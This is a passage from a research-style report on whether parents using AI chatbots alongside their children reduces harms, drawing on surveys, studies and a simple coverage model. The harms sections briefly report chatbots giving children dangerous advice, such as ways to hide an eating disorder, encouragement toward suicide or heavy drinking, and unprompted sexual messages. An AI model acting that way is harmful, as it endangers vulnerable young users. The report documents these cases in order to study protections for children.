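Children have little reason to hide ordinary homework questions, so false answers are among the harms most likely to come up in a shared session, though any given session may not contain one. If, for illustration, one answer in 50 is wrong and a session contains ten answers, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In more than four sessions out of five, the parent would have no false answer to catch, and the child might conclude that the chatbot is always right.

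In *If My Toy Could Talk*, instructors planted factual errors in the replies of AI toys, and children checked the replies against a text they had read. A parent could try something similar by asking a chatbot for a paragraph with one false statement and letting the child find it.

Younger children may have the most to learn from a parent beside them. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, children aged 4 to 6 trusted a voice assistant's explanations over another child's, even when the explanations were circular. A parent would easily notice that "it rains because water falls from the sky" explains nothing. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, 10- to 13-year-olds designed more confident chatbots than 14- to 18-year-olds did.

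Most of the children in the Uppsala experiment already knew that AI could be wrong, so a specific habit, such as opening the cited source, seems more likely than a general warning to carry over to when the child uses AI alone. A parent will be most useful on subjects the family knows, as with the Brandi Carlile character.

### Sexual and violent content

Parents can usually recognise explicit content, and most worry about it. They are much less likely to see it in a shared session, because few teenagers would ask for it in front of a parent. They could still catch content that the child didn't ask for, as Noah's mother did when a character's messages took on sexual undertones.

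A parent may also be there at the wrong time. Parents and teenagers in *What Parents Can See* both describe chats that began innocently and later became explicit. A mother who joins for the first ten minutes may see only a harmless story and be wrongly reassured.

Adults also disagree about milder romantic role-play. Yu, Mohi and colleagues describe 12 adults who accepted it under certain conditions, partly as practice for real relationships, and six who thought it unacceptable for anyone under 18. There was strong agreement that sexually explicit chats are inappropriate for all minors. A father who would allow flirting can still object when a character tells his daughter not to tell anyone, and can explain to her why an adult who wrote that would be dangerous.

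Violence in AI chats can be compared with violence on television, where an adult's criticism made children less aggressive immediately after a programme. But a child who role-plays a violent scene with AI is helping to write it, and might react differently to criticism of a story that is partly their own. There is no similar experiment on sexual chats with AI. For sexual content, limits in the product itself look more dependable than a parent's presence. In *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a viewpoint article from May 2026, Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker call for products for minors to contain no sexual content.

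### Dangerous advice

Radesky and colleagues cite reports of chatbots advising young people to stop taking medication, hide the smell of alcohol or harm themselves. Such advice can do severe damage even if it is rare. Most parents would recognise the blatant cases, as Ella's mother did when a character encouraged heavy drinking. A plausible but wrong answer about a medicine is harder to spot, particularly for parents who trust AI on health.

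The greater problem is that children in danger will often ask alone. A girl who wants to hide an eating disorder has good reason to hide the conversation from her parents too. One parent in *What Parents Can See* described a chatbot that had given a child ways to conceal an eating disorder, and another found encouragement towards suicide in a daughter's chat history. Parents can't discover such advice by sharing a session on another subject. They can find it by reading the chat log, though possibly too late.

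Talking beforehand might still help if it makes the child more willing to tell a parent about a frightening reply. This is plausible, but none of the studies of families and AI tested it. A parent should not count on an earlier discussion about chatbots to protect a child who is already in crisis.

### Emotional dependence

Dependence is probably the harm that co-use is least able to catch. It develops over weeks, often late at night, and the child may behave differently around other people. According to Fox News, Radesky told a US Senate committee that children turn to AI "when they're lonely, when they don't know who to talk to", which are times when no parent is beside them.

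The children most drawn to a warm chatbot may also be the hardest for parents to reach. Kim, Xie and Yang found that adolescents who preferred a warm chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred a transparent one, by about half a standard deviation. They were also more stressed and anxious. The participants only read short transcripts, so the study measured preference, not dependence. Still, co-use is hardest for families who already find it difficult to talk.

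The chatbot's wording also made a difference in the experiment: adolescents felt less close to the transparent chatbot (2.8 out of 5) than to the warm one (3.6), though their ratings of how helpful the two were did not differ significantly. It is unknown whether a parent could achieve the same by reminding a child that AI has no feelings, and the child may already know this and still like the chatbot's company.

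Some parents may respond by taking the chatbot away. This could protect a child who is neglecting sleep and friends, but many of the teenagers on Reddit described AI as a comfort, and some had nobody else to talk to. A parent who asks what the child gets from the chatbot can better judge whether removing it would do more harm than good.

### Private information

A parent sitting beside a child can stop them from typing a home address. But with a parent reading along, children probably won't disclose the information that matters most, such as their sexuality or a family argument. Yu, Sharma and colleagues found that parents thought mainly about details such as names and locations, and underestimated how much children might reveal about traumas, medical records or sex.

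A parent watching the chat can't see what happens afterwards to the information the child shares. Radesky and colleagues warn that companies could use children's insecurities for targeted advertising, and that a security breach could expose them. The parent would have to read the company's privacy policy, and even then might not know how well the company protects the data.

A child could keep following a simple rule against sharing names and addresses when using AI alone. A rule about confidences is harder to make, because a child can't get advice about a quarrel without describing it. *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that adolescents with higher emotional intelligence were less likely to share personal data with AI. This correlation doesn't show that a parent could change what a child shares by talking about it.

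### Reliance on AI for schoolwork

Nearly all the parents whom Yu, Sharma and colleagues interviewed worried that AI would do their children's thinking for them. *Protective-Design Pre-Emption in Child-Facing Generative AI* (2026) cites two studies that support this worry, one on how AI "without guardrails" can harm learning in high school mathematics and another on a "learning penalty" in Chinese secondary schools.

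Co-use is well suited to catching a chatbot doing a child's homework, because homework is common and a parent can see who is doing the work. If the chatbot writes a whole paragraph, the parent can close the laptop and ask the child to explain what it wrote. This borrows from the television trial in which three-year-olds learned more when they had to answer questions. It also helps the parent judge whether the child understood the work, since a finished essay looks much the same either way.

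A child who explains every paragraph of an essay to her mother may still copy the next one from the AI when she is alone, especially if the essay is due in the morning. Practice at explaining could plausibly make a child more reluctant to hand in work she doesn't understand, but there is no direct evidence of this for AI use.

### What co-use can be expected to do

*Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* (2026), a review of research on early childhood, reports that adults' joint engagement "appears to moderate" the developmental impact of AI, but notes that direct evidence on young children and AI remains limited. There is even less evidence on how discussion affects solo use.

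In the table, "measured" means researchers observed something directly in families or parents dealing with AI, even if only in a few cases. "Extrapolated" means the prediction comes from other media, other ages or indirect evidence about AI. "Unknown" means the evidence is too weak to support a prediction.

| Harm | Would it appear in a shared session? | Would a typical parent recognise it? | Could discussion change later solo use? |
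|---|---|---|---|
| False answers and overtrust | Sometimes (measured in a few families) | Often on familiar subjects, less often on others (extrapolated) | Perhaps, if the child learns a specific way to check (extrapolated) |
| Sexual content | Occasionally if the child didn't seek it (measured in a few families); rarely if the child did (extrapolated) | Usually, if it is explicit (extrapolated) | Unknown |
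| Violent content | Sometimes, especially in open role-play (extrapolated) | Usually (extrapolated) | Perhaps, for a short time (extrapolated from television) |
| Dangerous advice | Rarely in a real crisis (extrapolated) | Usually if blatant, less often if it resembles good health advice (extrapolated) | Unknown |
| Emotional dependence | Rarely (extrapolated) | Long hours more often than confiding (extrapolated from Reddit posts) | Unknown |
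| Privacy loss | Names and addresses sometimes, confidences rarely (extrapolated) | Basic details more often than intimate ones (measured in 13 interviews) | Perhaps for simple rules (extrapolated); unknown for confidences |
| Reliance on AI for schoolwork | Often (extrapolated) | Usually, if the parent watches the child work (extrapolated) | Perhaps, if the child practises explaining the work (extrapolated) |

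## Which families use AI together, and which do not?

Shared use can protect only children whose parents take part, and no representative survey seems to have measured how many parents do. Several surveys have covered whether parents know about their child's AI use and whether they talk with their child about it. Shared use with discussion is probably no more common than these conversations, since it includes them.

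### How many parents know, and how many talk

McClain and colleagues report that 64% of American teenagers in Pew's survey said they used chatbots, but only 51% of their parents said their teenager did. Of the other parents, 18% of the total said their teenager did not use them, and about three in ten weren't sure. Pew surveyed parents and teenagers from the same households, so at least one in five of the teenagers who use chatbots (13 out of every 64) has a parent who doesn't know it.

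The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of more than 4,000 American and Australian families. In the survey, 38% of children said they had used generative AI in the past week, while 27% of parents said their child had. Some of the other parents may have known that their child uses AI, but not that the child had used it that week.

More parents seem to know about their children's AI use than two years ago. *What Do Parents Know about Generative AI in Schools?*, a report by the American education research centre CRPE, describes a summer 2024 survey of over 1,800 American households. Most parents either didn't know whether their children used generative AI or thought they didn't. Education Week (2026) reports that in February 2026, 56% of 1,511 parents of public-school pupils believed that their children used chatbots. But children's use has grown too,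 so parents may not be catching up.

Just over half of the parents in Pew's survey said they had talked with their teenager about chatbots, and roughly four in ten said they never had. *What Parents Can See* (Liu, Wang and Yip, 2026) reports another survey, in which only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months.

Both figures may be right, because the questions differ. A father who warned his daughter about cheating a year ago could answer yes to Pew's question and no to the one about the past six months. The six-month figure is more useful for judging whether discussion could affect how a child uses AI today. Shared use is presumably even rarer than discussion, and parents on Reddit mentioned it in only 3% of their posts about AI companions.

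Parents may also believe they know more than they do. Eira, Rasouli and Charisi (2025), in *Parents Perceptions About the Use of Generative AI Systems by Adolescents*, surveyed 159 parents of 13- to 17-year-olds. According to a summary by Jazdauskas (2026), in *Family-Based Regulation Practices of Children’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, about 40% admitted they did not keep track of their children's AI use, yet nearly half believed their children told them about it. Some of these children probably do, but parents who assume their children would mention anything important have little reason to sit down with them and look.

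Jazdauskas also surveyed 189 Lithuanian parents of schoolchildren. 10% had clear rules about generative AI, 29% had general or informal ones, 37% had none, and 23% had never thought about it. The parents were a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for Lithuania as a whole. Parents who have never thought about the subject haven't decided against getting involved, and might start if someone suggested it.

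The parents in the Education Week survey wanted pop-up warnings before sensitive topics (86%), alerts when a child discusses something harmful or illegal (85%) and a requirement for parental permission (79%). These measures restrict or supervise a child's use, and they take less of a parent's time than using AI together does. However, the parents may only have been choosing from the options the survey offered.

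### Families who already share an account

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 families who shared a ChatGPT account. They describe six types of family, which differ in control, trust and how often parents and children use ChatGPT together.

How often a family uses AI together is a weak indicator of how well the parent oversees it, so it makes sense to consider the two separately. Suppose two mothers both use ChatGPT with their sons every evening. One distrusts it, keeps the password to herself and questions most of the answers. The other thinks it is wonderful, and her son uses it freely when she isn't there. A survey that measured only frequency would put them in the same group, although the second boy is much more likely to get a wrong answer that his mother hasn't checked.

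Trust in AI also doesn't always mean less parental control. Jazdauskas's summary of the interviews describes sceptical parents who strictly limited AI because they feared data leaks or unsuitable content, and others who trusted the built-in safety filters but still wanted to monitor what their children did.

A shared account can also give parents a false sense of control. According to Jazdauskas, some parents allowed AI only through the family account and assumed this would let them know what their child was doing. But they often couldn't tell when the child had used it or what for, especially if the child used it in short bursts. Sharing an account is therefore different from co-use, and a survey should ask about them separately.

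The six types come from 12 families, an average of two per type, so they illustrate how families can differ but can't show how common each type is. The study also left out parents who had never shared an account with their child, the families who matter most for the question of uptake.

### What predicts whether parents get involved

There is much more research on who talks with children about older media. A 2023 meta-analysis pooled 32 studies published between 1992 and 2019, with over 21,000 participants. The main predictor of active mediation was the parent's involvement with the child (r = 0.156), and the main predictor of restriction was a negative attitude towards media (r = 0.161). Both predicted mediation better than demographics.

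Parental involvement, the best predictor of active mediation, accounts for only about 2% of the variation in it (r = 0.156). The link is also close to circular, because a parent who is involved in a child's life will talk with the child about more things, including media. Still, the result suggests that parents who worry about AI are more likely to ban it than to use it with their child. The link between involvement and active mediation was stronger for adolescents (r = 0.230), perhaps because talking about media takes more deliberate effort with a teenager than with a six-year-old.

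**Confidence.** Krantz, Kirkvaag and colleagues (2026), in *Digital mediation, parental self-efficacy and social context*, surveyed 177 parents of children aged 3 to 14 in a small Swedish municipality. They measured parental self-efficacy (parents' confidence in their own parenting) on a scale from 0 to 480. With each additional 10 points, the odds of doing more active mediation than the typical parent in the sample were 1.2 times as high. A score 50 points higher would multiply the odds by about 2.5 (1.2⁵), raising a 50% chance to about 71%.

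Confident parents also set more rules, so they seem to do more of everything. The survey can't show whether the confidence comes first, since a good conversation about a game might make a father more confident. Only about 4% of the municipality's parents took part, and they were presumably more interested in parenting than most.

**Digital skill.** Confidence with technology is separate from confidence as a parent. Wang cites a study of eight European countries in which parents with broader digital skills did more of every kind of mediation. Wang also cites an American study in which parents were more likely to be highly involved if they were more confident with technology or spent more time on screens themselves.

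If the same is true of AI, many parents start at a disadvantage. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that researches and reviews children's media, reports that more than two-thirds of children and teenagers use AI regularly, compared with under half of parents. A mother who has never used a chatbot is unlikely to suggest using one together, though her son could show her how.

In the Lithuanian survey, parents whose children used generative AI, or probably did, rated their own ability to understand and manage that use at 62 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for parents whose children didn't use it. This is more likely because parents feel less competent once they have to manage their children's AI use than because children take up AI when their parents feel less competent. If so, surveys that ask parents how capable they feel may partly measure how little AI use they have had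 to manage.

**Education.** Krantz and colleagues cite earlier research in which more educated parents did more active mediation, but they found no significant link with education in their own sample. The 2024 American survey found that more educated parents were generally more supportive of AI. That support might make parents keener to explore a chatbot with their children, or less inclined to check its answers.

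**Gender.** In the Swedish survey, mothers had 2.6 times fathers' odds of doing more active mediation, although the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.0). The parents in studies of AI at home are mostly mothers. Women made up 65% of the 1,004 American parents surveyed for *AI and Parenting*, by the Chicago hospital Lurie Children's, and all 11 parents who completed the Character.ai study were mothers. It is therefore hard to tell whether fathers use AI with their children less often or just answer fewer surveys.

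Swedish parents who talked about their children with schools, health services or support groups had 2.2 times the odds of doing more active mediation. Talking with friends and family made no significant difference. Schools might therefore be a good way to encourage shared use, but in spring 2025 American parents were getting little or no communication about AI from them, according to CRPE's *AI is moving fast but school responses and parent opinions are not*.

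Some parents may leave teaching about AI to the school. In *A Process Framework of Family AI Use in Early Education and Care*, a Chinese parent said the family hadn't looked into AI because "we thought he already learns this at school". If the school also assumes that parents will do it, neither may teach the child to use AI.

Long or irregular working hours are an obvious obstacle to co-use, but there is little evidence on them. The Swedish survey covered education and native language but not working hours. The best hint comes from the Character.ai study, where nearly a third of the families withdrew for lack of time, even with payment. Co-use at home is unpaid, and parents who work evenings would find it harder still to make time for it.

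### Parents who step back as children grow up

The best evidence on how parents' involvement changes over time comes from Wang's study of six European countries, although it is not about AI. It analyzes surveys that 9,881 adolescents in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Italy, Poland and Portugal filled in at school in the spring of 2021, 2022 and 2023, though not all of them answered every year. They were 14 years old on average at the start.

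The adolescents rated how true seven statements about their parents were, from 1 to 5. Three were about whether their parents set rules for the internet. The other four were about whether their parents talked with them about it, suggested safe ways to use it, encouraged them to explore or helped when something bothered them. Wang then used a statistical method called latent profile analysis to group adolescents with similar patterns of answers, and settled on three groups.

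| Average in 2021 | Disengaged parents | Moderate parents | Active parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adolescents | 40.2% | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Rules (1–5) | 1.50 | 2.77 | 4.13 |
| Talk, help and encouragement (1–5) | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.33 |
| Checking or controlling use (1–5) | 1.50 | 2.24 | 3.04 |
| Life satisfaction (four-point scale) | 3.26 | 3.43 | 3.47 |
| Negative feelings (four-point scale) | 2.48 | 2.41 | 2.27 |
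| Belief in their own abilities (four-point scale) | 2.94 | 2.89 | 3.04 |
| Sensation seeking (five-point scale) | 3.32 | 3.12 | 3.06 |

Parents who set more rules generally also talked more, and no group had parents who set many rules but rarely talked. A Spanish study of 4,371 students, which Wang cites, also concluded that the amount of mediation matters more than the type.

The label "disengaged" is a little harsh, because the disengaged and active groups differ much more on rules (2.6 points) than on talk (1.1 points). If the talk scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of the adolescents with "disengaged" parents would score above the middle of the talk scale. A girl whose father sets no rules but often asks what she has been reading online could easily be in this group. The 40.2% is therefore not the share of adolescents whose parents never discuss the internet with them.

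In Estonia, 58.4% of adolescents had disengaged parents, compared with 23.0% in Portugal. Wang suggests that people in a highly digital society like Estonia may think it normal for children to manage online by themselves, while Portuguese families have a stronger tradition of close involvement. This is plausible, but Wang did not test whether the questions meant the same thing to adolescents in each country.

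#### A threshold for some outcomes

Wang describes the results for wellbeing as a threshold. Adolescents with disengaged parents did worse than the moderate and active groups, which differed less from each other. For life satisfaction, the gap was 0.17 between the disengaged and moderate groups but only 0.04 between the moderate and active groups. If parenting caused these gaps, a disengaged parent could achieve most of the benefit by becoming moderately involved. This would be encouraging for shared use, since occasional sessions are much easier to arrange than daily ones.

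But only three of the six outcomes clearly followed this pattern: life satisfaction, family support and sensation seeking. On negative feelings and belief in their own abilities, adolescents with moderate parents did no better than those with disengaged parents, and only those with active parents did better. For support from friends, the only significant difference was between the active and disengaged groups.

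The differences are also small. The gap in life satisfaction between the disengaged and active groups is about 0.3 standard deviations. The data come from a single year, and the same adolescents reported both their parents' behaviour and their own happiness, which can exaggerate the link between them. None of the six outcomes measured harm from media.

#### The drift away from involvement

The share of adolescents with disengaged parents rose from an estimated 35.5% in 2021 to 44.6% in 2022 and 53.6% in 2023. (The 2021 figure is lower than 40.2% because this analysis also includes adolescents who didn't answer in 2021.) The two-year increase ranged from 12.1 percentage points in Portugal to 25.2 in Italy. Over the same period, the share with active parents fell from 26.3% to 14.8%.

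Parents who had stepped back rarely became involved again. About 93% of the adolescents in the disengaged group were still in it a year later, while only 59% of those with active parents were still in the active group. Age explains some of this, since older adolescents were more likely to be in the disengaged group from the start. Wang therefore recommends reaching families when children are between 10 and 13, before most parents have stepped back.

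The size of the drift is uncertain. Only 42% of the adolescents who answered in 2021 answered again in 2023, and the model estimates what happened to the others. The first survey took place during the pandemic, when many families spent far more time at home than usual. Some of the drift may have come from parents getting tired of supervising screens, or from life returning to normal.

Teenagers use chatbots more as they get older, while their parents become less involved. However, none of the surveys covered co-use, and the last one took place only a few months after ChatGPT came out. Parents who have given up on rules about screen time might still enjoy trying out a chatbot with a 15-year-old, especially if the teenager knows more about it than they do.

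### Are the children most at risk the least likely to have help?

If shared use works but mainly happens in well-off, close families, it could widen the gap between children who are already safe and those who aren't. Some evidence supports this concern, but the evidence on income is weaker than one might expect.

In Pew's survey, 43% of parents in households earning under $30,000 a year had talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 56% in higher-income households. Teenagers in households earning under $75,000 were also twice as likely as others to use Character.ai, so poorer teenagers may be more likely to use a companion app and less likely to discuss it at home. Wang also cites a systematic review of 32 studies, which found that the link between screen media and poor mental health depended on family background and that adolescents from poorer families were at greater risk.

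Three in ten parents in lower-income households would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 18% of all parents. Black parents were also more comfortable with this than Hispanic or White parents. Parents who are comfortable with it may see less need to step in, but their children may also have less reason to hide that they confide in a chatbot.

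However, in the spring 2025 survey, children from higher-income families were more likely to use AI and to come across it, so they may be more exposed to ordinary problems such as false answers and reliance on AI for homework. This could also partly explain why higher-income parents are more likely to talk to their teenagers about chatbots. They were more likely to say that their teenager used them, and a parent whose teenager doesn't has less reason to bring them up.

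The income gap is also small compared with the share of parents in each income group who don't report talking with their children about AI. That share is 57% among poorer parents and 44% among richer ones, so a programme that reached only poor families would miss many of these parents.

Families with fewer advantages don't always supervise their children less. In the Swedish survey, parents whose native language wasn't Swedish had 2.6 times the odds of being more restrictive than other parents, and 5.7 times the odds of being more "overprotective", which includes secretly checking what the child does. These parents may need help turning checks into conversations more than they need persuading to get involved, and they could hold those conversations in whichever language the family prefers.

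Poor family relationships may hinder co-use more than a low income does. In the experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang, adolescents who preferred a warm chatbot had poorer family relationships, and Internet Matters found that some children talk to chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to. Such children are unlikely to invite a parent to join them. In Wang's data, adolescents with disengaged parents were the most drawn to thrills and risks. But they rated their family's support at 3.45 on a four-point scale, only slightly below the active group's 3.57, so most of them seem to have parents they could turn to, even if those parents have stopped asking about the internet.

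Very little of this evidence concerns AI directly. *Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, describes the research on families as thin and largely descriptive. The families in the more detailed studies, such as the one on Character.ai, are also often the most advantaged.

To find out whether the children most at risk get the least help, researchers would need to know how each child uses AI, whether a parent ever joins in, and what the family's circumstances are. Pew already has some of this data. It asked teenagers whether they had used a chatbot for emotional support, and asked their own parents whether they talk with them about chatbots. Comparing these answers within each household would show whether the teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support are also the ones whose parents have never talked with them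 about chatbots.

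## How much of a child's AI use can parents share?

Coverage, the share of a child's AI use in which a parent takes part, depends on how long, when and where the child uses AI, and on how much time the parent has.

### How long children spend with AI

The most detailed measurements come from a parental monitoring app. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analysed data collected from the devices of 6,488 American children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. Of these children, 31.9% had used a generative AI app, ranging from 5.6% at ages 4 to 7 to 50.4% at ages 15 to 17. Those who had used one averaged 2.37 minutes a day, with a median of 0.18 minutes (about 11 seconds).

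These figures are minimum estimates because the monitoring app missed voice chats and anything in a web browser. It also mainly detected typing, so time spent reading replies probably counted for little. Use has grown since then. *Lost in the scroll*, a report by Qustodio, which sells parental controls, found that almost one in three children used the ChatGPT app in 2025, up from one in 11 in 2024.

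Children's own estimates are much higher. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, in which those who had used AI the day before reported spending about an hour on it. That is 25 times the measured average of 2.37 minutes, but the hour covers only days on which the child used AI, while the measured average includes days without any use. For a typical user, the true daily average is probably in between.

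The averages also combine many light users with a small group of heavy ones. Three-quarters of the users in Maheux and colleagues' data averaged 0.84 minutes a day or less. The published quartiles imply that these lighter users accounted for at most about 11% of the total time, so the heaviest quarter accounted for at least about 89%. Parents could therefore share much of a typical child's AI use but very little of a heavy user's, and heavy users account for most of the time children spend with AI.

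The table shows how much of a child's AI use one shared 20-minute session a week would cover. The first three rows are invented, and the weekly total includes the 20 minutes.

| Child's AI use | Minutes a week | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| An hour on one day a week | 60 | 33% |
| An hour on three days a week | 180 | 11% |
| An hour every day | 420 | 5% |
| Heaviest user in Maheux and colleagues' data (172.5 minutes a day) | 1,208 | 2% |

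### When and where they use it

Parents can't join in at school, where much of children's AI use takes place. The shares below are Maheux and colleagues' average minutes for each part of the day divided by the weekday average.

| Age | Have used an AI app | Share of weekday use from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | Share from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 20.5% | 24% | 61% |
| 13–14 | 42.0% | 33% | 57% |
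| 15–17 | 50.4% | 35% | 49% |

A mother who sat beside her 16-year-old from the end of school until 10 p.m. would therefore miss about half of the weekday use. About two in five users had used an AI app at least once between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., when most parents are asleep.

Many parents are also still at work for part of the afternoon. *Internet of Children 2026* (Bigaj, Ciesiołkiewicz et al., 2026) used data recorded on the phones of Polish children aged 7 to 14 in November 2025. Phone use peaked at around 3 to 4 p.m., before parents get home, and again at around 8 to 9 p.m. Bigaj and colleagues conclude that children use their phones most when adults are busy. This is plausible, but the phones did not record where the parents were, and the peaks are for all phone use, of which AI is a small part. During the month, 43% of the children used ChatGPT and fewer than 4% used companion apps.

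Most children who use AI do so on their own device, which a parent has no particular reason to pick up. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of those who use AI, 78% did so on their own phone, computer or tablet, 44% on a school device and 26% on a shared family device. Sharing is easier with younger children. Of the AI users aged 9 to 12, 37% used a family device and 64% their own, while 94% of those aged 16 and 17 used their own.

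### How much time parents have

Time diaries give a rough upper limit on how much of a child's AI use parents can share. According to Growing Up in Australia's *Who do adolescents spend their time with?*, Australian children aged 10 and 11 spent 2.6 hours with their parents on a weekday and 5.4 hours on a weekend day. At ages 14 and 15, they spent 2.2 and 4.3 hours. That is about 24 hours a week for the younger children and 20 for the older ones. If children are awake for about 100 hours a week and use AI at random moments, a parent would be around for 24% of the younger children's use and 20% of the older ones'.

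*Creating Versus Negating Togetherness* reports that in American time diaries from 2003 to 2018, mothers recorded being in the same room as their teenager for 24 hours a week, while teenagers recorded 15. By the teenagers' count, the ceiling on shared AI use would be about 15%.

Actual coverage is surely much lower, because parents can be in the same room without taking part. Adults whose youngest child is between 6 and 12 have a child under 13 in their care for about five hours a day while they do something else, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A father who cooks while his daughter types at the kitchen table can help if she calls him over, but he isn't sharing the session.

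Time that parents set aside for their children is much scarcer. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, adults in households where the youngest child is between 6 and 17 spend an average of 50 minutes a day on childcare as their main activity. Across all households with children under 18, adults spend an average of only 2.4 minutes a day talking with children as their main activity. That figure leaves out conversation during meals and car journeys, when most family conversation happens. One shared 20-minute AI session a week would add nearly three minutes a day, more than doubling the average.

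Families can exceed the ceiling if the child uses AI only when a parent is free. This is realistic for a nine-year-old who uses the family computer at weekends. For a 15-year-old with a phone and homework due tomorrow, expecting a parent to share even 5% of AI use looks optimistic unless the teenager seldom uses it.

### What low coverage can achieve

A simple model shows how much protection such low coverage could provide. Suppose that harm is spread evenly over a child's AI use. Then the share of harm that shared use prevents is:

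reduction in harm = s × d × c + (1 − s) × t

Here s is coverage, d is the chance that the parent spots a problem in a shared session, and c is the chance that discussion then corrects it. The last term is carry-over, where t is the reduction in harm when the child uses AI alone.

For illustration, let s be 5%, d 60%, c 70% and t 5%. None of these values comes from measurements of AI use. If a child would otherwise meet 1,000 harmful replies, 50 would come up in shared sessions, where the parent would spot 30 and correct 21 of those. Carry-over would prevent 47.5 of the 950 that come up when the child is alone. Co-use would therefore correct or prevent 68.5 of the 1,000, or about 6.9%, including 4.75 percentage points from carry-over.

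| Change to the example | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9% |
| Parent spots and corrects every problem (d and c are 100%) | 9.8% |
| Coverage doubles to 10% | 8.7% |
| Carry-over doubles to 10% | 11.6% |
| No carry-over | 2.1% |
| Solo use becomes 5% more harmful (t is −5%) | Harm rises by 2.7% |

A parent who oversees perfectly does only slightly better than a mediocre overseer. Doubling how much of the parent's guidance carries over to the child's solo use helps more than doubling the share of use the parent joins, although nobody knows which is easier to achieve. A parent with 20 minutes a week would probably do better to teach a habit the child can use alone, such as opening the source that a chatbot cites, than to try to catch as many mistakes as possible.

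The bottom row matters because carry-over could be negative. A mother might relax her other rules after a few reassuring sessions, or a boy might trust a chatbot more after seeing his father rely on it. In the example, a 2.2% increase in the harm from solo use would cancel out everything the parent catches.

The true value of t is unknown, and research on older media doesn't settle it. The DVD trial found little sign of carry-over, but the essays against television violence still had an effect four months later. The model also treats t as fixed, though it presumably depends on the number and quality of the sessions. Ten sessions may teach a child more than one, but the fiftieth probably adds very little.

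### Private conversations

The model is too optimistic about the most sensitive uses because harm isn't spread evenly. In Common Sense Media's survey, 57% of the children who use AI had asked it about their health or body, and 37% had used it to discuss their feelings or personal problems. The share who had discussed feelings was 29% at ages 9 to 12 and 48% at ages 16 and 17, so private use becomes more common at the ages when parents step back.

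A teenager is unlikely to confide in a chatbot with a parent watching. Suppose a girl shares 10% of her homework sessions but only 0.5% of the sessions in which she confides in a chatbot. With the same d, c and t as before, shared use would prevent 8.7% of the harm from homework sessions. If nothing carried over to the private conversations, it would prevent only 0.2% of the harm there. Her overall coverage might still be 5%, but that figure would be a poor measure of her safety when she is upset.

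Parents can also find out about private use if the child tells them. In the survey, 17% of chatbot users had seen something from a chatbot that they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. Of these, 33% had told a trusted adult about the most recent time, 53% had not, and the rest preferred not to answer.

Making children more willing to tell an adult could matter more than increasing coverage. If the share who told an adult rose from 33% to 50%, adults would hear about 17 more of every 100 such incidents, whereas with 5% coverage a parent would be present for about five. But adults would hear about these incidents only afterwards, and only if the child realised that something was wrong, so they would not hear about a chatbot's flattery from a child who enjoyed it.

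Some children take part in parental mediation themselves, by going to a parent unprompted or limiting their own use. Rose and Middling (2025), in *Preteens social media use*, interviewed nine British children aged 9 to 12 together with a parent. In four of the interviews, the child had gone, or would go, to a parent when something on social media was worrying or confusing. In eight, the child limited their own use, for example by keeping the phone on silent. The sample was small and mostly middle-class, and children may describe more openness when a parent is present.

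### Why teenagers may need less company

Teenagers want more control over their own lives, and those who dislike a parent reading along can easily wait to use AI until the parent has left the room, if they have a device. In the Swiss study by Mayen and Camerini, 53% of the adolescents had a laptop or computer with internet access at about 13. At 16, 90% did, and nearly all had a smartphone.

Mayen and Camerini also review earlier research on how adolescents react to control. Teenagers who find rules too strict may secretly spend more time on screens, and those whose parents are strict and less open may be less likely to ask for help. Most of this research is about rules. A parent who sits down beside a teenager isn't imposing a rule, but it may feel much like one if the teenager can't refuse.

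Teenagers can have autonomy while their parents stay involved. Mayen and Camerini distinguish two kinds of autonomy: making decisions without one's parents, and acting on values one accepts as one's own. The second kind is more consistently linked to wellbeing, and parents can support it by taking a teenager's view seriously and giving reasons for their rules. A joint session could support it if the teenager agreed to it and chose the subject. For example, a father could ask his daughter to show him how she revises with a chatbot, instead of asking to see her chats.

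In the model, more parental company could also backfire. Suppose a parent doubles coverage from 5% to 10%, but the teenager resents it and learns less from each session, so carry-over falls from 5% to 3%. The total reduction in harm would still be 6.9%, even though the parent spends twice as much time. If the teenager also became more secretive, the reduction would be smaller.

Research on family time weakly supports the same conclusion. In a study of mothers' time summarised by the US child-health institute NICHD, the total time mothers spent with their children seemed to make no difference to the children's behaviour, emotions or school results. But adolescents whose mothers spent more time actively doing things with them had fewer delinquent behaviours. This is a correlation, and mothers may do more with teenagers who are already well behaved. The study also didn't separate shared meals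 from watching television together.

Teenagers may still want their parents around. Many continue to spend time with them well into adolescence, according to Penn State's *Time with parents is important for teens' well-being*. Occasionally using AI together, perhaps when the teenager starts using a new kind of AI or has seen something odd, seems a reasonable compromise between constant parental presence and none, though no study of AI has compared the two.

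Parents may find it easier to establish a habit of talking about AI when children are younger. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) recommends asking how AI products work, why companies built them that way and how they make children feel. A ten-year-old can answer the last question as well as an adult. But in Common Sense Media's survey, 47% of children aged 9 to 12 said no parent or guardian had talked with them about using AI safely.

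### Can parents be taught to do this?

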